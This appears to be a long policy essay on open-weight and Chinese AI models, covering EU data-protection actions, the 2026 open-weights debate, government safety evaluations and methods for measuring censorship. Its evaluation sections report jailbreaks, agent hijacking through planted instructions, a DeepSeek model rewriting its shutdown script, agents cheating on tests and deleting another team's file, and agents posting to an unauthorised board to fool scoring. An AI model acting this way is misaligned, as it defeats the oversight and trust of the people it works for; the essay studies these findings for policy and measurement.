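In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its app collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was breaking the law by sending German users' data to China without showing that the data were as well protected there as in the EU. In May 2025 Kamp asked the company to stop the transfers or withdraw its app. It did neither, so in June Kamp used the Digital Services Act to report the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it from their German stores.

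Both actions concern data that travel from a user to DeepSeek. If a hospital in Milan runs R1 on its own server, DeepSeek receives no data, so there is no transfer for a regulator to stop. The hospital becomes responsible for its patients' data under the GDPR. In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products but exempted open models that run locally without contacting the company's servers.

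Data protection law could still apply to the weights on other grounds. The EU's data protection authorities said in a joint opinion in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. They also said that a company using another developer's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. A regulator could therefore question the Milan hospital's use of R1, but it would need evidence about the model and its training, which is much harder to get than evidence about an app's data transfers.

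### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned these legal questions into a public dispute. Nvidia responded to reports that American officials might restrict Chinese models by organising an industry letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft counts more than 270 signatories. According to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models.

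Both sides have money at stake. Axios notes that companies selling closed models would benefit from stricter scrutiny of open ones, and Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models would increase Nvidia's chip sales.

The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can study and adapt. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer supports their argument. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that when the company tried to analyse the attack, commercial American models refused to examine some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

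In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because such a ban is unlikely to reach criminals and terrorists. But he doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests only for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

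The Hugging Face case provides little evidence about biology. A company can patch its software within hours of finding a flaw, so defenders gain a great deal from the same tools that attackers use, but no one can vaccinate a country that fast. The letter's argument is convincing for much of cybersecurity, but not for Amodei's example.

Mandatory testing could still amount to a ban. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander observes that Anthropic's statement praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A closed model with those abilities could pass a test because of its developer's filters, which an open model would not have.

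David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to any agency that approves models. He called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that it would cause long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which "will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune (2026)). His prediction about China looks less certain since China proposed its export controls and DeepSeek published its release policy. But neither is a testing law, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work.

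### Waiting for harm, or releasing by stages

Alexander expects open weights to become unsustainable but opposes restricting them in advance. Alexander argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small disaster will come first and governments will then act quickly. Alexander admits this argument could fail because bioterrorism is so rare that nobody may attempt it between the two stages.

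Recent events provide some early evidence for this prediction. According to the House committees, hackers used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. Two months later, the United States had not restricted open weights in response, although an attack on American banks might have prompted a stronger response.

*Beyond the Binary* rejects waiting for a disaster before acting, because a developer can't take back the model that causes it. The paper instead proposes stages, with stricter conditions for stronger models, as in the tiers that Chinese scholars have proposed. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, who wrote the paper, develop the idea in an article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Developers might eventually give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. A laboratory studying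 vaccines, for instance, might get a biology model that the public could not download.

Petropoulos and colleagues' main example of the present system is OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025. As a test before release, OpenAI trained it to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. OpenAI's careful test protected the public only from gpt-oss, which is why Petropoulos and colleagues want one standard for all developers.

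At the top level of staged release, a verified laboratory holds the weights and can copy them, and one theft or leak would make the model public for good. Developers could reduce that risk by keeping the weights on a secure server and letting the laboratory use the model there, but the laboratory would then rely on a hosted service again, and the provider could cut it off.

The lower stages are more workable because they only require tests before publication, but they depend on countries agreeing on what the tests should measure. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would not stop attackers from getting capable models elsewhere. If only the United States and Europe adopted the stages, an equally capable model could still be available from Hangzhou after one failed the tests in California.

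## What tests of misuse and loss of control have found

Tests give little evidence that China's content rules make its models harder to misuse, even though the methods that train a model to avoid questions about Tiananmen Square can also train it to refuse help with a cyberattack. Chinese open-weight models usually offer less protection than the best American closed models, but both groups refuse most openly malicious requests. American models also differ widely, and in one test of cheating the two worst models were American.

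Evaluators run three kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as how far it gets in breaking into a network. Safeguard tests check whether it refuses harmful requests, sometimes using a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past refusals. Loss-of-control tests look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as cheating on a task or interfering with a shutdown.

### CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek

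In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists the DeepSeek models as R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models included GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of these.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when subjected to a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), from the standards agency NIST. CAISI, which is part of NIST, also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the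 American ones to follow the hidden instructions.

CAISI also asked political questions and found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Yet DeepSeek's models gave in easily to people seeking harmful help.

CAISI later extended the political test and ran it on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. On average, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, with lower scores in Spanish and Arabic. A business that tested Kimi only in English would have missed most of this agreement. The Chinese-language score was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI published no safeguard results for Kimi K2 Thinking,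 so its resistance to misuse is unknown.

### GLM-5.2 refuses malicious wording but not the work itself

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested it with 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even with a publicly known jailbreak.

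The evaluators then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that asked for much the same work without stating a malicious purpose. In each, the model had up to 300 messages to turn a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. It never refused. Security researchers also do this work to show that a flaw is serious, so a model that always refused would be less useful to them. But criminals can also make these requests without stating their purpose.

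SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Such refusals protect strongly against misuse, but they also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when American models would not help it analyse the July break-in.

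GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so the result shows how readily the models answer such questions more than how dangerous they are.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. CAISI put it in a simulated office and planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the publicly available attacks worked. Attacks tailored to each model were more successful. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand these longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models.

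When Quelle and colleagues asked Chinese models to write posts critical of China, GLM-5.2 was by far the most willing, while DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models avoided most of them. GLM-5.2 also had better protection against misuse than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models in CAISI's tests. If political restrictions brought wider protection, GLM-5.2 should have had the weakest protection of the three. But three developers are too few to establish a pattern, and the two studies used different versions of Moonshot's Kimi.

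The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a more favourable picture of Chinese models. They refused every severe non-political request, while the American models refused slightly fewer. These requests were plainly harmful, like CAISI's 30. Chinese developers can evidently train their models to refuse such requests, and the weaknesses appear mostly when the purpose is unstated or the user tries to get past the refusal.

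### Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first used all 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, ten of which CAISI had used to test GLM-5.2. The second, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

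| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24 percent | 32 percent | Significantly higher |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | Not stated | 1 of 10 attempts | Up to 7 of 10 attempts |

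The one complete attack matters more than the average, because a criminal can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. But the simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no active defenders and had been built with a route to the goal, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

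Kimi's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The agencies had switched off the filters on the American closed models to measure their full ability, so the table compares the models' abilities and does not show which tasks the public versions would refuse.

The agencies published these findings on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights, and ran only a selection of tests because of how Kimi was hosted. If they used Moonshot's own service, the company allowed a simulated break-in even though its filter rejected an encyclopedia paragraph on Taiwanese frigates. The assessment does not specify whether that filter was active. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Kimi "curbs cyber offense", so Moonshot may since have tightened its controls.

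UK AISI separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and found its work "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model refused a few of the shorter tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far in the attack, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

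### Shutdown scripts and cheating agents

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that co-wrote the Shanghai risk framework, also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform began in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for some of the increase.

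Concordia found in November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them, ChinaTechNews reported. Even 12 percent is high for an agent with access to important systems, and someone who downloads the weights is likely to see a rate nearer to 40 percent. Other companies' models would need the same test to show whether DeepSeek's is unusual.

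The American security company Gray Swan provides a broader comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task properly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

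| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 percent |
| Four open-weight models | Include Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | 16.6 to 44.1 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

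The two worst models are American and closed. Google's results range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, a wider spread than among the four open-weight models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) places Nvidia's, Z.ai's and Moonshot's models near the bottom. Nvidia is American, which makes it harder to attribute the group's weak results to Chinese rules.

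The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5 the range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so Gray Swan cannot tell it apart from Gemini 4 Neon with much confidence. But the gap between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

A low score in one test does not mean that a company has solved the problem. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test were meant to work in isolation but posted over 70,000 messages to an unauthorised shared board, looking for ways to fool the test's scoring system, according to Faisal. This episode led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The same month, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The rate of attempted cheating was 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, with three other OpenAI and Anthropic models in between,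 according to Phoenix. These rates come from hacking tasks and use a different definition of cheating, so they are not comparable with Gray Swan's.

### Less safety training

One explanation for the gap is that Chinese developers put less work into safety. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek apparently released V3.2 in December 2025 without testing its safety first. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking.

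Companies' safety practices do not divide neatly by country, though. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a "substantial gap" between the top three companies, led by Anthropic, and a lower group made up of two American companies, xAI and Meta, and three Chinese ones, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also found differences between the safeguards of four American models. An attacker could get past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, whereas those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held.

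CAISI's results offer better evidence about training, because the agency ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters. The differences between the models must therefore come from their weights, and Z.ai's training probably made GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking. Z.ai has also become more careful about releases. In August 2026 it announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

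Developers of open-weight models may also have less reason to train them to refuse harmful requests, because, according to UK AISI, someone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily. The training still protects ordinary users and people who rely on a hosted copy, but it won't stop a determined attacker for long.

### Missing service-side filters

Part of the gap in CAISI's safeguard tests comes from filters that run alongside the models. CAISI tested the public versions of Claude and GPT-5.5, including their filters, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without such filters, as a user with their own servers would. This comparison is right for judging what an attacker can get, but it overstates the difference in how well the developers trained their models.

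The DeepSeek shutdown test shows how large the effect of filters can be, since it changed only the filters. CAISI could run a similar comparison on American models. It already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters, which it used to reduce refusals in the capability tests. Putting its biology questions to those versions would show how much of GLM-5.2's disadvantage remained.

American open-weight models provide another check, because they also lack filters but their developers aren't subject to Chinese rules. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break. Attackers succeeded in 11.4 percent of attempts against it, compared with 0.3 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Nemotron also did badly on a test of resisting hidden instructions, in which Google's newest models were among the strongest.

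Nemotron's results suggest that openness, or the way developers of open models train them, matters independently of nationality, but it is only one model. CAISI has published ability scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, which were close on hacking. Kimi led 50.5 to 42.2 on one benchmark and trailed 40.0 to 49.5 on the other. A comparison of their safeguards would have been more useful, since the models had similar abilities and both had open weights. The CAISI and UK AISI evaluations described here include no model from Mistral or any other European developer.

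### Lower capability

Less capable models can have weaker safeguards because they are worse at recognising an attack. For example, an agent has to work out that a sentence in an email is a planted instruction and not a request from its user. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model of its time and also the hardest to hijack. Its capability could explain that resistance just as well as better training could.

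Capability does not seem to explain the whole gap. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, one of the American models in CAISI's security and safeguard tests. UK AISI's cheating results don't follow ability closely either. Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind that spring's large jump in hacking ability, cheated least of the five. According to Phoenix, the institute thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

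Lower capability also limits the harm a poorly protected model can do. GLM-5.2 accepted every task in building browser attacks, but it scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench as a whole in CAISI's run, compared with 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. For now, the models with the weakest protection are not the most dangerous in the hands of an expert. But UK AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. It treats this lag as the time defenders have to prepare.

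### Evaluators with a stake in the result

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American companies. CAISI tested DeepSeek under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and assessed cost and adoption as well as security. When the department released the results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates".

The choice of tests can greatly affect how capable a model appears. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but in May CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at eight months. Both had an interest in the result. CAISI's estimate is probably closer to the truth, because it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and some of them were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to them. DeepSeek could still fairly object that a rival government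 chose the list.

CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. It judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, as UK AISI's results on short tasks had also suggested. The two agencies' findings are not fully independent, because Britain is an American ally, but they used different tasks.

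A Beijing organisation reported the shutdown finding about a Chinese company, which makes it harder to dismiss as American rivalry. Private evaluators have interests of their own. Gray Swan, for example, pays for its public tests but sells private ones to AI developers, and it is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. It still published the results of the November contest, in which Nvidia's model came last.

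## How to compare the effects of national rules on model behaviour

Chinese-developed models refuse more questions about Chinese politics than American ones do, but this does not prove that Chinese law is the reason. The two groups also differ in their training data, main language, customers, company policies and often ability. Liu and colleagues say that because of these differences, their own comparison of Chinese and American models cannot identify the effect of regulation. To measure that effect directly, researchers would have to compare a Chinese model with the one the same company would have built if China had no Interim Measures. They cannot observe that second model, so they have to look for comparisons that come close.

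Grouping models by country can also hide differences within a country. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how favourable each description was. They found differences between regions, but also among the American models, and between Chinese models aimed at foreign users and those aimed at domestic ones. A model's behaviour may therefore depend on the market its company wants to serve as well as the law the company must obey.

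### Difference-in-differences

A model that refuses many questions about Tiananmen Square may simply refuse many questions. Researchers can allow for this by adding control questions, which resemble the sensitive ones but which no rule restricts. They then calculate a difference-in-differences:

(Chinese models' refusal rate on sensitive questions − their rate on control questions) − (American models' rate on sensitive questions − their rate on control questions)

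With invented numbers:

| Invented refusal rates | Sensitive questions | Control questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 36 percent | 6 percent | 30 points |
| American models | 2 percent | 1 percent | 1 point |

(36 − 6) − (2 − 1) = 29 percentage points

Subtracting the control rates removes each group's general caution. Subtracting the American difference removes whatever makes the sensitive questions harder for any model, such as descriptions of violence. The remaining 29 points include everything that affects only Chinese models and only on sensitive subjects. These influences could include law, training text written under decades of censorship (which can slant even American models), and a company's belief that its customers dislike political controversy.

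The calculation also assumes that caution adds a fixed number of percentage points to the refusal rate rather than multiplying it. In the example, sensitive questions double the American rate from 1 to 2 percent. If they also doubled the Chinese rate, from 6 to 12 percent, the unexplained part would be 24 points, not 29. A study should report both figures.

Researchers can rule out some explanations by adding additional comparisons that should show no difference. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek's ratings of scenarios about institutions with those of four Western models. In Chinese, DeepSeek's ratings differed modestly from theirs on these scenarios but not on control scenarios. That pattern fits content moderation better than a general difference in how DeepSeek handles Chinese. But the test included only one Chinese model, so a peculiarity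 of DeepSeek could produce the same result.

### Changing one detail of a request

Liu and colleagues did this with place names. As a control, they included non-political requests, such as help organising a charity book drive for a library in Guangzhou or Wuhan. Anyone can repeat this experiment cheaply on new models.

Its main flaw is that it shows what a model reacts to but not how the model came to react that way. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, although no Chinese regulator supervises their training.

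Researchers could tie the experiment more closely to the law by basing their questions on the 31 risks listed in the Chinese standard. They could write pairs of questions on the same subject, with only one question in each pair falling under a listed risk. Some pairs should concern subjects that the list covers but Chinese websites discuss freely. If models restricted their answers on those subjects too, the rule would explain the restriction better than the training data would.

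### The same developer before and after a rule

Zhipu, now Z.ai, published ChatGLM2-6B in June 2023 and ChatGLM3-6B in October 2023. The Interim Measures took effect between the two releases, on 15 August. Anyone with both sets of weights can still ask the two models the same questions. Comparing their answers would keep the company the same, whereas Pan and Xu compared models from different companies around 15 August.

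The introduction of TC260-003 in February 2024 allows a more distinctive test than the earlier date, because it set a 5 percent limit on refusals of permitted questions. If developers were responding to the rule, later models should have refused fewer permitted questions while still refusing the forbidden ones. Censored training data would give no reason to expect that combination.

The main flaw is that much else changes between two releases, including the training data and the model's ability. The earlier model was also subject to some regulation. The CAC had published a draft of the Measures in April 2023, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 2017 law and 2020 provisions that already required companies to filter online content.

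Comparing behaviour before and after a law passes can mislead, as research on deepfakes shows. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that after a bill passed and a major deepfake website closed, there were about 737 more posts a week than expected. But the rise seems to have begun before the bill passed, and Britain was enforcing its own online safety law at about the same time. The researchers could not attribute the start of the rise to a single date.

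A comparison group that the rule does not cover helps in estimating the rule's effect, provided that both groups were following the same trend beforehand. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the comparison group to study the effect of a writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada, after checking that the countries' earlier trends were similar. American open-weight models from 2023 could serve as the comparison group for ChatGLM, but there are too few versions from before August to check the trend properly.

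Even if a model's behaviour changes sharply when a new rule takes effect, the change can have another cause. GPT-4.1 began refusing more pages about Israel in August 2025, but Dai and colleagues found no similar rise in GPT-5's refusals. A new law or company-wide policy would normally have affected both models.

Official records can sometimes connect an order to a particular change. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report on its 2025 campaign, in which the CAC says that the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive content. The CAC has an interest in making its campaign look effective, but its report is more direct evidence of regulation's effects than a difference in refusal rates is.

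### Domestic and overseas products

Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen models from servers in Beijing and Singapore. A researcher could send the same questions to the same dated version of a model in both places. If the Beijing service restricted more answers, the difference could not come from the training data, because the weights would be identical.

The main flaw in this comparison is that a company may apply Chinese restrictions everywhere. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied the filters of Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They found the same blocking and the same servers when they connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. If the two Qwen services gave the same answers, that could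 mean either that the law has no effect or that it affects foreign users as much as Chinese ones.

To run an "overseas" test, a researcher needs separate products or accounts, because connecting from another country is not enough. Chinese services often accept only phone numbers from certain countries, and mainland Chinese numbers are tied to identity documents.

### Hosted and downloaded copies

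DeepSeek's models suit this comparison because the company publishes the weights and also runs an API and an app. A researcher can run one version locally and put the same questions to the local model, the API and the app. Testing the app matters because API tests miss some restrictions. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw services shut down whole conversations, and they note that repeatedly asking blocked questions can get an account suspended.

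Ablove and colleagues detected some filters without access to the models' weights. They read the traffic between the browser and the company's server and sometimes found a nearly complete answer that the model had written and a filter had then withheld. Across five attempts, the services blocked questions very consistently but answers much less consistently, so a single attempt could miss a filter.

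Comparing the downloaded and hosted versions of a model shows where a restriction is, but not whether the law required it. It also misses any restriction present in both. If DeepSeek trained its model to avoid discussing Tiananmen because of the content rules, both versions might refuse, and the comparison would show no difference.

Comparing a base model, which has had only pre-training, with the finished chatbot can fill part of this gap. Alibaba has published both for several Qwen models. If the base model describes the killings and the chatbot refuses, the restriction probably came from post-training.

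### The same service inside and outside the EU

In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in ten languages on the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They used matching prompts that differed only in the election named, recorded when a safeguard blocked the answer, and found large inconsistencies between languages. But they used a Dutch internet address wherever they could, so the study compares elections rather than jurisdictions.

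Someone could repeat the test at the same hour with Dutch and American connections and accounts. Copilot is a good candidate because it is part of Bing, which the Digital Services Act covers as a very large search engine.

The main flaw in comparing users in different countries is that companies often find it easier to apply one policy worldwide. The Dutch injunction against xAI protects people living in the Netherlands, but a photograph doesn't show Grok where someone lives. If xAI responded by blocking all edits that undress people, a comparison of Dutch and American users would show no difference, even though the order had changed the service everywhere.

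### Questions, controls and languages

Researchers who test models only on subjects censored in China can find only Chinese restrictions. They also need questions on subjects that are sensitive in the EU and the United States. For the EU, these could include requests to deny the Holocaust. American law bans little political speech, so the American questions should cover subjects on which companies face lawsuits or official pressure, such as suicide, abortion pills and diversity programmes.

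Naseh and colleagues separate "global" refusals, which most models share, from "local" ones, which are found in only one developer's models. Requests for instructions to build a weapon usually produce global refusals. The distinction depends on which models are used for reference. If they were all American, a restriction that only American companies impose would look global.

Control questions should match the sensitive questions in form and seriousness. Researchers could pair a question about the 1989 killings in Beijing with questions about the students whom National Guard troops shot at Kent State University in Ohio in 1970 and the Algerian demonstrators whom Paris police killed in 1961. The events differ in scale, but all three involve state violence against protesters.

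Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions are less closely matched. They include questions about the Great Chinese Famine and the Communist Party's propaganda department. If a model also restricts its answers to some of these, subtracting the results for them removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Questions about human rights abroad carry a similar risk, since CEIAS found that Kimi's answer to a question about Australia included Party leadership.

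The wording of questions needs the same care. Pan and Xu point out that a model may respond differently if a question calls Ai Weiwei an artist rather than a pro-democracy activist. They wrote their list in June 2023 and advise later researchers to update it.

Every question should name the country it concerns, because translation can otherwise change which country the answer is about. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven American and Chinese models about 60 topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of the answers to English prompts were based on American rules, and 53.3 percent of the answers to Chinese prompts were based on Chinese ones. All seven models showed the same tendency.

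Researchers should ask questions in Chinese in both simplified and traditional characters. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* cites research in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when asked in simplified characters but not in traditional ones. Asking the same questions in a language such as French shows whether a difference is specific to Chinese or appears in any language other than English.

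### Grading the answers

Refusals are easiest to count, but counting only refusals misses much of what the rules could change. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, argues that Chinese information control also involves choosing what to tell people, and that some Qwen models give slanted answers only in English. A grader should at least distinguish between an accurate answer, a false or incomplete one, a deflection, a refusal and a block by the service.

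To judge accuracy, researchers need a written standard for each question. Pan and Xu, for example, required an answer about Gao Yu to state that she is a journalist who was arrested. Without such a standard, a grader could accept a fluent paragraph that leaves out the arrest as an answer.

AI models can grade thousands of answers, but they may share the bias under study. Wang and Suresh therefore had a person label all 2,520 answers in their study without knowing which model had written each one. A second person independently labelled 150 of them, drawn from every combination of model, language and instructions.

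Having the same AI grader rate an answer repeatedly adds little information, because a grader that misunderstands an answer once will probably misunderstand it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Researchers also need to record the exact model version, provider, settings and test date. Companies change hosted models without notice, so a difference between a Chinese model tested in March and an American one tested in September may be due to the test dates rather than national rules.

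### Why 14,500 answers can be worth 287

Asking 145 questions 100 times each produces 14,500 answers, but they are not all independent evidence. When Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 four requests 100 times each, it openly refused the one for the page "History of abortion" 100 times, "Abortion" 88 times, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and "Skilled worker" never. After the first few attempts at "Skilled worker", the next 90 added almost no information.

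Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. A correlation of 0 means that the repeats are independent, and 1 means that they are all the same. With 100 answers per question and an assumed correlation of 0.5:

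1 + (100 − 1) × 0.5 = 50.5

14,500 ÷ 50.5 ≈ 287

The 14,500 answers carry about as much information as 287 independent ones. If a model refused 36 percent of the time, the corrected margin of error would be about 5.6 percentage points. Treating every answer as independent would give a margin of about 0.8 points.

| Questions | Repeats of each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
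| 145 | 1 | 145 | 145 |
| 145 | 10 | 1,450 | 264 |
| 145 | 100 | 14,500 | 287 |
| 1,450 | 10 | 14,500 | 2,636 |

At this correlation, 145 questions can never yield the equivalent of more than 290 independent answers, however often they are repeated. Adding questions helps far more than repeating them. The true correlation varies between studies. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured 0.258 in a test of when models name individuals, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

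The correction applies to a model's average refusal rate. If two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise, because each question's difficulty affects both models. Pan and Xu therefore used the 145 questions, rather than the 14,500 answers, as the units in their statistical comparison.

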